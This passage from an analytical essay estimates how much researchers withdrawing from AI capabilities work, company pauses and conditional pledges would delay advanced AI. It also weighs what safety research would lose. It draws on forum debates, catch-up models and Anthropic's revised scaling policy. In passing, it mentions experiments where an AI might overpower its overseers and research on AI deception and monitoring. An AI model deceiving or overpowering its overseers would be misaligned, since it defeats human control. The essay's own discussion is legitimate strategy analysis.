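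Schulman's account mostly supports Christiano, and Schulman knew the system. It suggests that OpenAI could have built a similar product without RLHF after some extra months of work. But Schulman described only what was possible, and Habryka also doubted that anyone would have tried. The method Schulman described is similar enough to RLHF that earlier work on RLHF might have helped people think of it.

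### Estimates for Anthropic and for one student

A commenter on Karnofsky's *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* (2023) guessed that Anthropic's existence had sped AI up by three to five months. The commenter argued that in mid-2023 only Anthropic had products near OpenAI's level, and that without this pressure OpenAI could have taken longer over ChatGPT and GPT-4. The commenter also distrusted the argument that others would have done the same anyway, because it requires too much certainty about what would have happened otherwise and leaves out the investors that one more competitor attracts.

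Karnofsky, who hadn't yet joined Anthropic, doubted that releasing a product some months early would make transformative AI arrive equally early. Had OpenAI held ChatGPT back, research would have continued, and the leading companies already had enough money to work at nearly full speed until GPT-4. GPT-4 would have been just as impressive and earned just as much. Releasing ChatGPT a few months earlier made little difference if investors respond to what AI can do, but more if they need time to react after a first shock. He guessed that the truth was somewhere in between.

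Karnofsky treated GPT-4's release date as fixed, though, while the commenter believed Anthropic had hastened GPT-4 too. Even if the commenter is right about both dates, the three to five months are the value of T, which still has to be multiplied by f. If pressure from products drove a third of progress, for example, Anthropic brought advanced AI forward by 1 to 1.7 months.

In another discussion, a commenter estimated that if a bright doctoral student stayed out of AI, the effect on when AGI arrives would be "about zero", because so many universities, companies and governments work on AI. Even if OpenAI withdrew, the effect would be real but small.

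But the same commenter guessed that if a fifth of capabilities researchers left for safety research, progress would slow by 5 to 10 percent. That implies an exponent of 0.23 to 0.47, in line with the estimates from spending. In the hypothetical field of 10,000 people, 2,000 departures would then delay the new capability by 1.3 to 2.7 months, or half an hour to an hour per departure. A student choosing a career may be able to treat that as zero, but it can't be exactly zero for everyone if the departures together cause a delay. Someone replied that most people's expected effect on solving alignment is also close to zero, so a student has to compare two tiny effects.

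### Do small accelerations compound?

Conjecture rejects the argument that a contribution doesn't matter if others would soon have made it. Few people work at the cutting edge of machine learning, and before ChatGPT they faced little market pressure, so an idea that seems obvious to one researcher may not occur to the others.

Conjecture's example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. According to Conjecture, a small group around AI Dungeon, a text game that uses a language model, knew the technique for a few years before it became widely known, which made progress much slower. Christiano replied that the technique spread around the time models became good enough to benefit from it, and that people inside AI companies had already discussed it many times. If he is right, f was close to zero until the better models existed, so even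 a long T caused almost no delay.

Conjecture also argues that small accelerations compound. If progress is exponential, a small advance today becomes a large gap later. In the comments, it gave the example of a discovery that attracts $2 billion of extra investment, which then grows by 20 percent a year. One way to test this is to assume that total investment would otherwise have been $100 billion and grows at the same rate.

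| | Without the discovery | With it | Gap in money | Gap in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | $100 billion | $102 billion | $2 billion | 1.3 months |
| In ten years | $619 billion | $632 billion | $12.4 billion | 1.3 months |

The gap in money grows sixfold while the gap in time stays the same, as Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind pointed out in reply. He wrote that on an exponential curve, one only has to estimate how long the rest of the field would have needed to make the same advance, and compounding doesn't lengthen that time. He also noted that the "small" step in Conjecture's graph equalled a third to a half of the time left until catastrophe.

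If the speed of progress depends only on the level reached so far, an advance moves the field to a later point on the same curve, and the field stays ahead by the same amount of time from then on. One commenter wondered whether the lead might compound on a hyperbolic curve, which gets steeper faster than an exponential, but under this condition it doesn't.

An event's effect can compound when it brings in money or people before it brings results. ChatGPT may have advanced research very little in its first week and more a year later, once companies had spent the new investment. The commenter on Anthropic had something like this in mind when calling a product's head start a lower bound on how much sooner transformative AI would arrive. But the total effect still has a limit. If models, money, staff and chips are each at most three months ahead of where they would have been, and none of them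 holds the others back, advanced AI arrives at most three months early. Karnofsky similarly couldn't see how bringing each of these forward by three months could speed up AI development overall by more than three.

The gain can also shrink. Christiano thought that making AI look a year better in 2023 might bring powerful AI forward by only half a year, because building chips, training people and developing products all take time. A commenter from the research group AI Impacts was more cautious. In the group's preliminary data on AI and other technologies, a large advance seemed to have no effect on the percentage rate of later progress. That would mean head starts neither grow nor shrink, but the dataset was small and the group hadn't done rigorous statistics.

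Conjecture is right that many small accelerations add up, and so do many small delays. This is a reason to count everyone who would withdraw, but it doesn't justify multiplying each person's effect.

### The example with replacement

With an influence weight of 5, the 1,000 concerned capabilities researchers provide 36 percent of their field's input. If the field loses all of that input, capabilities research slows by 16 percent and the new capability arrives 4.6 months later. If other people replace half of it, the field loses 18 percent of its input, research slows by 7.6 percent (to 0.82^0.4 of its old speed), and the delay falls to about two months.

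The figure of one half is an assumption, and it implies that replacements are there from the start. If nobody filled the gap for a year and new people then filled it completely, the delay would be nearly the same, at 12 × 0.16, or 1.9 months.

In this calculation, replacements are only new people or those who move over from other work. The exponent of 0.4 already accounts for remaining researchers who would have made the same discoveries anyway and who now have more compute each. Counting them again as replacements would underestimate the delay.

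The delay also depends on who gets replaced. Suppose, as before, that 50 of the 1,000 are leaders who count as 81 people each. If companies replaced all 950 others and none of the leaders, they would replace 95 percent of the people but only 19 percent of the input, and the delay would still be 3.5 months. High influence weights are hard to reconcile with high replacement rates, because someone a company can easily replace shouldn't have had a high weight. If everyone in the example had a weight of 1, replacing half of them would reduce the delay from one month to half a month.

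When a capabilities researcher resigns, the company looks for someone to fill the job. But the 300 safety researchers lose their jobs because their employers shrink or lose interest, so there are no vacancies to fill. Even if these researchers are still able and willing to do the work, it continues only if they find other jobs or funding, or if other employers expand their own safety teams.

Conjecture argues that prestige, investors' money and excitement over new models favor capabilities work much more than alignment. Shah answered that this hadn't been his experience at the two places he had worked. He thought many alignment researchers respond more to social pressure from their peers, a wish to do something meaningful, and discomfort at contributing to a problem that could end humanity. That suggests many of the 300 would want to continue, but they would still need jobs.

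If people stop doing safety research that helps companies sell products, the companies will probably find others to do it. Christiano expected RLHF to happen anyway for this reason. Research that matters only for more dangerous future systems lacks this commercial demand, so losing the people who do it could delay it longer.

One of Christiano's critics argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, his work on it hadn't helped safety either. Christiano replied that doing something sooner, and in a different way, matters. That is fair, but it applies to capabilities as well as safety. Anyone who discounts a researcher's effect on capabilities because someone else would have done the work should also discount the effect on safety, though not necessarily at the same rate.

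The table shows how the result depends on the two rates, with a capabilities weight of 5, a safety weight of 1 and the usual exponents. The last three columns give the safety work done by the time the capability arrives, as a percentage of what it would have been without the withdrawal.

| Capabilities input replaced | Delay | No safety input replaced | Half replaced | Three quarters replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
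| None | 4.6 months | 93 | 106 | 113 |
| A quarter | 3.2 months | 88 | 101 | 107 |
| Half | 2.0 months | 84 | 97 | 102 |
| Three quarters | 0.9 months | 81 | 93 | 98 |

If half of the capabilities input comes back, about 65 percent of the safety input has to come back for safety research to break even. Safety needs the higher rate because the example gives it the higher exponent, so losing the same share of input slows it more. But the replacement rate for safety is probably lower than for capabilities, because capabilities jobs stay open and pay well while the lost safety jobs disappear.

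## When whole companies hold back

When a whole company stops capabilities research, its compute stops doing that research too, whereas the chips keep running when a single researcher resigns. Suppose a company has a quarter of the field's researchers and compute. If only the researchers stopped, research would slow by 11 percent, given the usual exponent of 0.4 for researchers. If the compute stopped as well, and had an exponent of 0.6, research would slow by 25 percent.

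Both figures treat the field as one pool of people and chips, but companies keep their methods secret and train competing models. If the leader stops alone, the frontier stands still until a follower reaches the leader's level. The time this takes is the catch-up time. If a follower stops alone, the frontier moves almost as fast as before, though the leader may feel less pressure to hurry. If all the leading companies stop together, the frontier stands still until the best company outside the agreement catches up. A small company that is far ahead can therefore delay AI more by pausing than a large company in second place can.

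The delay also depends on which work stops. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives estimates from the AI Futures Project's model. Delaying a pretraining run by six weeks while other research continues would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Waiting 14 days before using each new AI model for AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to every new AI model, and each delayed model delays the next.

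### How a follower catches up

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leader and a follower that learns from it. The follower's speed is

speed = r + δ × G,

where r is the speed of its own research, G is the gap in capability, and δ is the fraction of the gap that diffusion closes each month. Diffusion happens when the follower reads the leader's papers, hires its staff or trains on its models' answers. If the leader halts, the follower needs

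ln(1 + δG/r)/δ

months to catch up. Its own research closes a fixed amount of the gap each month, while diffusion closes a fixed fraction of whatever gap is left. Diffusion therefore fades as the follower gets closer, because the leader has less and less to teach it.

The table shows a simple case with constant r and δ. The follower starts six months behind, moves as fast as the leader did, and needs 12 months to catch up.

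| Months since the leader halted | Gap, in months of the leader's old progress | Follower's speed, as a share of its initial speed | Share of progress from diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 100 percent | 80 percent |
| 3 | 3.5 | 67 percent | 70 percent |
| 6 | 1.9 | 45 percent | 55 percent |
| 9 | 0.7 | 30 percent | 33 percent |
| 12 | 0 | 20 percent | 0 percent |

In Gan's full model, where research also speeds up as compute grows and as AI systems help with it, the follower gets 81 percent of its initial progress from diffusion. Gan calculated that figure from the AI Futures Project's six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time; it was not measured directly. In the simple version, a four-month lag with the same catch-up time would imply 94 percent, and an eight-month lag would imply 58 percent.

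A follower with as much compute as the leader, and no need for diffusion, would close a six-month lag in 4.4 months, because the leader made the same progress earlier with less compute. So the lag alone doesn't determine how long a leader can safely pause. Catching up takes longer than the lag if the follower depends heavily on the leader, and may take less time if the follower could have led the field itself.

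Gan's paper is a preprint about rival countries, and he describes its inputs as illustrative. Diffusion should fade between companies too, since a company can't copy a discovery that its rival hasn't made. But the 12-month figure probably doesn't apply, because two American AI companies can buy the same chips and hire each other's staff. A close rival is therefore likely to resemble the follower in the 4.4-month case. A pause could also send some of the leader's researchers to that rival, which would speed up diffusion during the period when it fades in the model.

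### Slowing down instead of stopping

A leader can also slow down without stopping. In the simple version of the model, the follower never overtakes if the leader moves at least as fast as the follower's own research, which in the table is a fifth of the leader's old speed. At half speed, the gap shrinks from six months of the leader's old progress to about 2.2 months and stays there. If the leader later halted completely, it would stay ahead for about seven months instead of 12.

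As long as the leader stays ahead, the frontier slows down when it does, and so does the follower, which has less to copy. In Gan's full model, the leader normally puts half its compute into capabilities research and takes 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the leader puts in only 5 percent, the model's equations give about 33 months. Throughout that time, the follower would need at least 4.5 months to catch up.

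A complete halt does less in this model. If the leader stops for the first 12 months and then returns to full speed, it finishes after about 23 months, a delay of only five months. The delay is short because Gan assumes the leader's compute doubles every six months even during the pause, and the leader uses all the new chips when it restarts. A real company might buy fewer chips during a pause, particularly if investors lost interest, and the delay would then be closer to the length of the pause.

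These results hold only if the follower does little research of its own. If the follower could keep pace without any diffusion, a leader that slowed to half speed would lose its lead.

### How far behind the followers are

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones. It estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't closely follow the Americans' work, which they do by training on the outputs of American models, adopting efficiency gains that American companies have already proven, and buying similar training environments and data at lower prices. The larger figure is still a lag, so it doesn't show how long Chinese developers would need to catch up if American ones stopped. But it supports Gan's assumption that diffusion matters a great deal.

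80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives a similar lag of six and a half months, based on dozens of tests. Most Chinese companies release their best models with open weights, so anyone can download and run them. The lag therefore also roughly indicates how far open models trail the best closed ones, though it compares countries rather than types of release. If American companies halted, anyone might be able to download a model about as good as theirs once Chinese developers caught up.

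80,000 Hours also estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much AI compute as China. In Gan's model, quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research, so a sixteenth of the compute gives a quarter of the speed. Gan's standard follower has only 13 percent of the leader's speed at the same capability. In one of his variations, a follower with 27 percent of the leader's speed and the same six-month lag catches up in 9.1 months. So if Chinese developers use their compute about as well as American ones, nine months seems a better guess for China than 12.

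The leading American companies are much closer to each other. xAI, for example, caught up with OpenAI in July 2025. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) calls the race between OpenAI and Anthropic the most important, and counts only five companies that have been able to spend the billions needed for a leading model. A rival two months behind with the same compute would catch up in about 1.8 months, according to Gan's equations. The frontier might therefore barely pause if only OpenAI or only Anthropic halted, but if both did, the pause could last until a third company caught up.

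### Anthropic's change of policy

Until 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, committed the company not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, regardless of what its rivals did. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, dropped that unconditional commitment. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

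Anthropic's reason is that the overall risk depends on every developer. If one company paused while others trained and released models without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation hasn't yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

An appendix still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. Both require a model that can do something like fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

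- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. It will stop delaying if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good.

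The first commitment amounts to what Carlsmith calls burning a lead, and how long rivals take to catch up limits the delay it can produce. Neither commitment covers a close race with a careless rival, where a pause alone would achieve least and the danger may be greatest. The old policy would have required Anthropic to hold back in that case too. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective July 8, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

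Many people had relied on the old promise. One participant in the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, as Odysseus was bound to the mast. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider such promises by AI companies worthless.

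Anthropic's reasoning is sound if a close competitor would continue without strong protections. But a promise to stop regardless of what competitors do can also influence them, and a company that withdraws such a promise makes its next one less believable. Agreements between companies depend on each believing that the others will keep them. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, OpenAI added a similar escape clause to its safety framework in 2025, under which it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protections.

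### Would rivals follow a leader that stopped?

The catch-up model assumes that the follower keeps going. The LessWrong post *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* describes a scenario in which Anthropic stops capabilities work for three months, moves all its effort to safety, lets outsiders verify the pause, and asks other companies to join. Its author expects enormous pressure on OpenAI and Google DeepMind to do so, since their leaders have both said things like "if the others stop, we would stop too". Meta, xAI and Chinese companies might not join, but the author doubts they would catch up much in three months.

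The author cites as evidence Anthropic's decision not to release its Mythos model immediately. Afterwards, the head of Germany's information security agency called for a German AI safety institute, which the author had thought unlikely. One commenter replied that the danger from Mythos was specific and easy to understand, and that if Anthropic paused over vaguer fears and restarted without much progress, outsiders might take its next warning less seriously. Someone in the same thread also argued that a company can make such a gesture only once, and that Anthropic could do more for a global pause by first gaining customers, talent and influence with governments.

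In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive makes a related case for staying ahead (Amodei, 2026). He writes that good safety practices spread because companies compete for the same staff and customers, and that a leading company can spread them more forcefully. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. But he concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". In Gan's terms, a leader that moves faster gives its followers more to copy, so any estimate of how much it improves safety practices should subtract this effect.

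The LessWrong post gives another argument for stopping. If a sufficiently capable AI can solve alignment, whichever company leads will use one to solve it, since no company wants to lose control of its own systems. If alignment is really hard, it doesn't matter which company fails. The argument leaves out the cases in between, where alignment is possible but takes time and care that one company would provide and another wouldn't. Anthropic's worry about careless rivals has most force in those cases.

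A pause by the leading company alone seems most promising if it is short, has a clear reason, and comes when rivals are already inclined to follow. If nobody follows, a three-month pause in a close race gains little time, but the company probably won't permanently lose its place at the front.

### How much time a joint slowdown could buy

Amodei began calling for a slower pace in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that risks could fall greatly "if slowing down bought us even an extra year or two" and companies used the time for alignment. He does not predict here that pacing would provide that time. He wants companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Some of this would need government support, but he thinks companies should also set standards voluntarily while laws are being written, according to The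 Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

In a passage that Qian quotes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, he also warns that Chinese projects will pull ahead if democracies slow down by more than their lead. A lead of six or seven months seems to leave much less than a year, but it understates the time available if diffusion matters as much as Gan assumes. A complete halt could last nine to 12 months before China caught up, and a slower pace could continue for longer. The 5 percent case delays the final milestone by about 15 months, within Amodei's "year or two", without losing the lead. ChinaTalk likewise concludes that limits on compute or on automated research would reduce the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it.

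Qian doubts that a bigger lead would make Americans more willing to slow down. Several people in Washington told her that the country should get further ahead first, but none could say how far would be enough. If no lead ever feels big enough, the country won't slow down even if its rivals would need longer to catch up.

Lifland thinks a year or two would be too short anyway. He expects that getting the risk very low would take many years, and a slowdown that long would require an agreement with China. He and Amodei mainly disagree about how much safety research remains to be done, which no one can determine from a catch-up model.

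In December 2022, Christiano guessed that concern about AI would cause three to six months of delay if the risks looked significant but subtle, and one to two years in a typical case where things were going badly. He expected worrying experiments to persuade the leading companies, for example tests in which an AI system seemed to have a real chance of overpowering its overseers. He thought institutions and politics would make a longer delay difficult. His forecast covers delay from regulation as well as voluntary restraint, so the voluntary part should be smaller.

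### Conditional pledges

A conditional pledge is a promise to stop if enough others stop too. It removes the fear of stopping alone, which many signatories of the July 2026 letter gave as the obstacle. Companies or researchers could make such pledges. For example, researchers might promise to stop capabilities work once 30 percent of their colleagues at each leading company had signed. Until then, signing would require little of them. The threshold has to apply to each company separately, because a pledge signed mostly at one company would slow that company and help its rivals.

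If the pledge's threshold is too low, companies may be able to replace everyone who stops, and if it is too high, the pledge may never take effect. Only about 4 percent of staff at the three largest companies signed the letter, which asked much less of them than the pledge would. But a pledge might gain more support than its first signatures suggest, since some people who would never stop with 4 percent of their colleagues might do so with 30 percent.

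Companies or countries may also be tempted to cheat after a pledge takes effect. In Gan's illustrative game, each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race, but a country that secretly advances while the other waits gets 3.2. Cheating is therefore the better choice unless the chance of getting caught is high enough. If the chance of discovery in time is 32 percent, and the other side would respond by restarting, cheating is worth 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0, or about 2.5, the same as keeping the agreement. Outside evaluators with the same access as employees, as Amodei proposes, could monitor companies for this kind of cheating.

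Monitoring gets harder as a pause continues. Because the stock of chips keeps growing, a follower that cheats at the start of Gan's pause needs 12 months to catch up, but one that cheats two years later needs only 5.7. The other companies must therefore detect cheating sooner, which costs more. With Gan's standard costs, the agreement remains worthwhile for about 19 months. Between rivals with equal compute, one six months behind the other, it is worthwhile only if monitoring is cheaper, and half the cost is low enough. Companies in a close race would therefore need cheap and fast monitoring from the first day.

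### The example with companies

Suppose the 10,000 capabilities researchers in the example work mainly at three companies. Company A leads and would reach the new capability in 24 months. Company B is three months behind A, and company C is six months behind. One or more of them stop for 12 months, while the others continue and move at A's old speed once they have caught up. The table shows the delay if followers take as many months to catch up as they are behind, and if they take twice as long, as in Gan's standard case.

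| Who stops for 12 months | Delay if catch-up time equals the lag | Delay if catch-up time is twice the lag |
|---|---|---|
| B only | none | none |
| A only | 3 months | 6 months |
| A and B | 6 months | 12 months |
| A, B and C | 12 months | 12 months |

The last row assumes that nobody else can catch up within a year. All the delays would be shorter if the paused companies stockpiled chips and restarted faster than before.

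The resignation of the 1,000 concerned researchers delayed the capability by about one month, assuming that everyone is weighted equally and nobody is replaced. A pause by company A alone delays it by three to six months, and A can keep its safety staff. If all 1,000 safety researchers keep working, a six-month delay lets them do 25 percent more safety work before the capability arrives. The resignations reduced that work by 19 percent.

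The comparison changes if the pause damages A's business, as Anthropic fears it would. With a safety exponent of 0.7 and a six-month delay, losing about 270 of the 1,000 safety jobs from the start would cancel the pause's benefit to safety research. With a three-month delay, losing about 155 would cancel it.

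## What safety research loses when concerned people withdraw

Withdrawal could harm safety research in more ways than the loss of 300 safety jobs in the example. *I Would Have Solved Alignment* also predicts that the people who build AI would ignore the remaining researchers' results, and that those researchers would share less with each other. Some of these losses would come within months and others only after a decade or more.

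### Safety jobs at AI companies

According to the post, companies hire alignment researchers because people there worry about AI, so those jobs would disappear if the worried people left. The researchers would struggle to find other alignment jobs, because qualified people who wanted to do this work already outnumbered the jobs available.

The differences between companies fit this argument. Glass.ai found 119 safety staff at Anthropic. *Safety's rounding error* puts about 200 at OpenAI but only two or three at xAI, whose employees were missing from the July 2026 letter. But xAI is younger, which may explain part of the gap. Companies also have commercial reasons to employ safety staff, since a model that misbehaves is hard to sell.

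Most safety researchers don't work at frontier companies. The field survey counted about 620 people in technical safety research in 2025. Sorting its entries by type gives 90 at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta combined, about 130 at universities, 50 in government bodies, and 350 at non-profits and smaller companies. The company figures are probably too low, as several readers said, but so are some of the others. Someone at a Berkeley research centre said it had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 listed, and noted that the survey was missing many Chinese groups.

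Published papers show a similar pattern. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to sort all 55,794 papers accepted by three major machine learning conferences from 2019 to 2026, and found 2,328 on AI safety. Google DeepMind's researchers contributed to 107 of them, OpenAI's to 74 and Anthropic's to 51, together about a tenth. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 that it could check, only 150 had a link to any safety organisation or funder on its list. These counts exclude preprints, blog posts and companies' unpublished research.

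Companies look more important to safety research when influential papers are given more weight. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* finds that American universities such as Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford are among the largest producers of safety articles, but that Google leads when only highly cited articles are counted.

Nobody seems to have tracked what happens to safety researchers after they leave AI companies. Some have done well. Christiano, for example, founded the Alignment Research Center after leaving OpenAI, and METR grew out of it. The field survey counted 31 people at METR, twice as many as at OpenAI.

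Moving between employers also seems common among prominent researchers. *What holds AI safety together?* examines co-authorship in 200 well-known safety papers by 1,815 authors. Fewer than 10 percent of the authors had more than one affiliation, but they made up over 60 percent of the best-connected quarter. Most of them had changed jobs mid-career. This is weak evidence about the 300, though, because someone who lost a job and gave up research would appear in the data with one affiliation or not at all, and people who choose to leave usually have somewhere to go.

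Donors could pay for some of the lost jobs. In the comments on Soares's *Request*, someone suggested that alignment organisations hire as many people as possible to keep them out of capabilities research. Another commenter objected that this would reward people for threatening to do capabilities work, and preferred better support for independent researchers and students. The worry behind the suggestion is reasonable, because if 100 of the 300 took capabilities jobs, they would replace a tenth of the 1,000 people who had left.

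A commenter on the 2023 post proposed that safety-minded companies stop capabilities work but keep employing their capabilities researchers, partly so that rivals can't hire them. The safety staff could then stay too, for as long as the company could afford it.

### Access to frontier models and compute

Some safety research requires the newest models. Researchers have to test a new model to find out what it can do, and experiments on how companies train their largest models need a lot of compute. The post predicts that alignment research will get worse without compute, cutting-edge systems and knowledge of how companies build them.

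The AI researcher Nora Belrose made a related argument in 2023. She was opposing a government pause that would confine researchers to GPT-4 and weaker models, but her reasoning applies to anyone who loses access to newer models. She argued that alignment research depends on feedback. Researchers try a method, see how the model behaves, and correct what went wrong. In her view, GPT-4 was already well aligned, so researchers had little left to learn from it. She also said that before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, alignment researchers mostly did theory, philosophical argument and toy experiments, and made very little progress. She credited the later progress to RLHF and to newer methods such as Constitutional AI, in which a model learns to follow written principles.

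But Christiano began his work on RLHF in 2017, three years before GPT-3. Researchers can apparently develop a useful method on weak models, even if they need stronger ones to find out how well it works.

Newer evidence supports part of Belrose's argument. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* found that papers on dangerous capabilities, deception by AI systems and monitoring of those systems grew from almost none as models improved. It would have been hard to study these problems in models too weak to have them. Yet most of the growth in safety papers has come from people outside the dedicated safety organisations. They presumably worked with models that anyone could download or pay to use, though the count doesn't record which ones. Interpretability, the largest topic with 657 papers, usually requires a model's internal weights, which outsiders can get only for open models.

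Better models seem to help safety research a lot, but many researchers don't need to work at the company that builds them. When individuals withdraw, companies keep releasing new models, and the best open models trail the frontier by about six and a half months. Working half a year behind the frontier limits researchers much less than being stuck with GPT-4. Belrose's argument is therefore stronger against a long halt by every company than against individual withdrawal.

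Inside access still matters for models that companies hold back, as Anthropic did at first with Mythos. It may matter more as AI systems do more of the research. On the safety problem that Fist and Khan describe, Anthropic's models achieved about four times the improvement that two human researchers did. If companies withheld such models, outside researchers would lose a powerful tool.

A commenter on the 2023 post replied that the best alignment work is theoretical and doesn't need large models. Byrnes also doubts that cutting-edge models are important for alignment research. The commenter added that if theorists are wrong but people follow their cautious advice, experimental safety research slows down, but capabilities research slows down even more. This assumes the point in dispute, since critics of withdrawal think it slows safety research more than capabilities research.

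People who discussed *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* also disagreed about the value of theory. Kwa spent a year on theoretical research at MIRI and came away preferring problems with more feedback. He repeated an example from the interpretability researcher David Bau, that many people in the 1940s and 1950s tried to work out from first principles how organisms pass on hereditary information, but it took crystallography data to reveal the structure of DNA. A commenter replied that the physicist Erwin Schrödinger had already predicted a stable molecule without a repeating pattern, and that his prediction guided the search. The example supports both of them, because researchers used theory to decide what to look for and data to determine the structure. If alignment is similar, researchers without frontier access could still make progress but would find it harder to tell which of their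 theories were right.

### Whether companies use the research

Safety research prevents harm only if the people who build powerful systems use it. The 2023 post predicts that if worried people leave, those who remain won't be interested in reading safety research. Another commenter divided the task into solving alignment, getting every frontier company to adopt the solution, and preventing anyone from later building an equally powerful system without it. The commenter doubted that a small group "carefully not talking to anyone else" could do the first and was certain it couldn't do the other two.

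This loss could be large even if no safety researcher lost a job. If a method's chance of adoption falls from 40 to 20 percent, its expected benefit halves. But nobody seems to have measured how often frontier companies adopt methods from outside, or how much worried employees help get them adopted.

Collaboration patterns offer a little indirect evidence. *What holds AI safety together?* found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced more papers than any other institutions but were much less central in the collaboration network than leading universities. It calls the companies insular. One reader objected that its sample of 200 papers is small, and that fellowship programmes which borrow supervisors from other institutions may make universities look more central than they are.

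But company staff do help with outside work. Google DeepMind's researchers led only 42 of the 107 conference papers they contributed to. If they learn new methods this way and bring them back to the company, their departure would remove one way that outside research reaches it.

The loss would probably be greatest for safety methods that cost money or make a model less useful. OpenAI didn't need much persuading to use RLHF in ChatGPT, because RLHF made the product better. A test that might delay a release for two months needs someone inside the company to argue for it, unless a customer or the law requires it.

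### Open exchange and MIRI's secrecy

MIRI's decision to keep most of its research private is the best-known case of safety researchers withholding results. In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018), Soares explains that MIRI was looking for concepts that would let people state the alignment problem precisely.

Soares thought such concepts might turn out like interval arithmetic, which tracks errors in a calculation but doesn't make computers any faster. In that case, publishing them widely would be a good idea. But they might also turn out like probability theory, which was central to the discovery of modern machine learning. He thought it was very hard to predict which, so he favoured long delays before publication. He added that this danger matters less if AGI is close, because new theory would have little time to influence how companies build it. On the example's 24-month path,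 secrecy about theoretical work would therefore delay capabilities very little.

Soares also expected secrecy to help MIRI's own research. He and his colleagues had noticed themselves avoiding ideas that might have dangerous uses, and they reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone knew the discussions would stay private. Secrecy would also let them spend less time explaining half-finished ideas to outsiders. He acknowledged that it would make working with researchers elsewhere harder, and called this "a real cost and not worth dismissing".

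In *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (Axios, 2018), Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, said the policy would at least produce data about its consequences. There isn't much data, but *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* gives an unusually detailed account of a small team that Soares loosely supervised in 2022 and 2023. Soares kept most of his detailed ideas to himself, and the team needed approval to pass on the ones he did share. Because the team's purpose was to absorb his way of thinking, its members struggled to tell which of their ideas had come from him. Sharing anything would have required a long conversation first, so they shared little.

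Kwa concluded that his team was "overly cautious with infosec", meaning controlling who heard its ideas. The 2023 post quotes this when discussing MIRI's policy, but Kwa was judging his own team's caution. Soares later commented that his agreement had left privacy decisions to the team's leader, and that he might not have made this clear to everyone.

The secrecy probably did some harm. When the team eventually talked to an outside researcher, he pointed out so many problems that Kwa would have left the project earlier if he had heard them sooner. Kwa also thinks full access to Soares's ideas would more likely than not have helped. But he mainly blames the disappointing results on the team's inexperience, Soares's unusual methods and the difficulty of communicating with him, so a more open version of the project might well have failed too.

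In the comments, Kwa roughly estimated the danger of sharing more. He gave a 15 percent chance that Soares's way of thinking was useful for building AI. If it was, he put the chance of it reaching AI companies at 15 percent with a careful team and 50 percent if the team talked to many people. The combined danger is about 2 to 8 percent. His earlier estimate of 45 percent for usefulness would make it 7 to 23 percent. Some secrecy could therefore have been sensible at the start but excessive after months without a breakthrough.

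MIRI has since given policy and communications priority over research. *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) calls it very unlikely that alignment research will progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. A commenter on the 2023 post thought MIRI had lost its leading role in AI safety partly because it published so little. Another replied that putting research ahead of communication had been a reasonable bet while MIRI was optimistic about its ideas. The outcome doesn't settle whether MIRI should have published more, because the research might have been disappointing even if MIRI had published all of it.

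Researchers can withhold some ideas and publish the rest. Byrnes decides case by case. He keeps an idea private if people will have to discover it on the way to AGI, and discusses it freely once someone else publishes it, so safety research loses open discussion of the idea only until then. He admits that these decisions are stressful and that he never knows whether he has made the right ones. He also warns that the unpublished part may be essential for alignment. Kwa suggests that a team work openly until it starts to produce impressive results and then work privately, though by then others may have learned the approach from its earlier papers.

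The loss to safety research from either rule should be much smaller than the 50 percent that Greenblatt supposed for a general publishing stop. Kwa's experience suggests that strict secrecy can seriously slow a team down, but one unsuccessful project isn't enough to estimate by how much.

### Standing to warn about the risk

The 2023 post argues that governments listen to warnings about AI mainly when they come from leading capabilities researchers. As an example, it notes that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, put famous AI researchers and company heads first on its short public statement on AI risk, rather than Yudkowsky. If worried people avoid capabilities work, governments will mostly consult experts who aren't worried.

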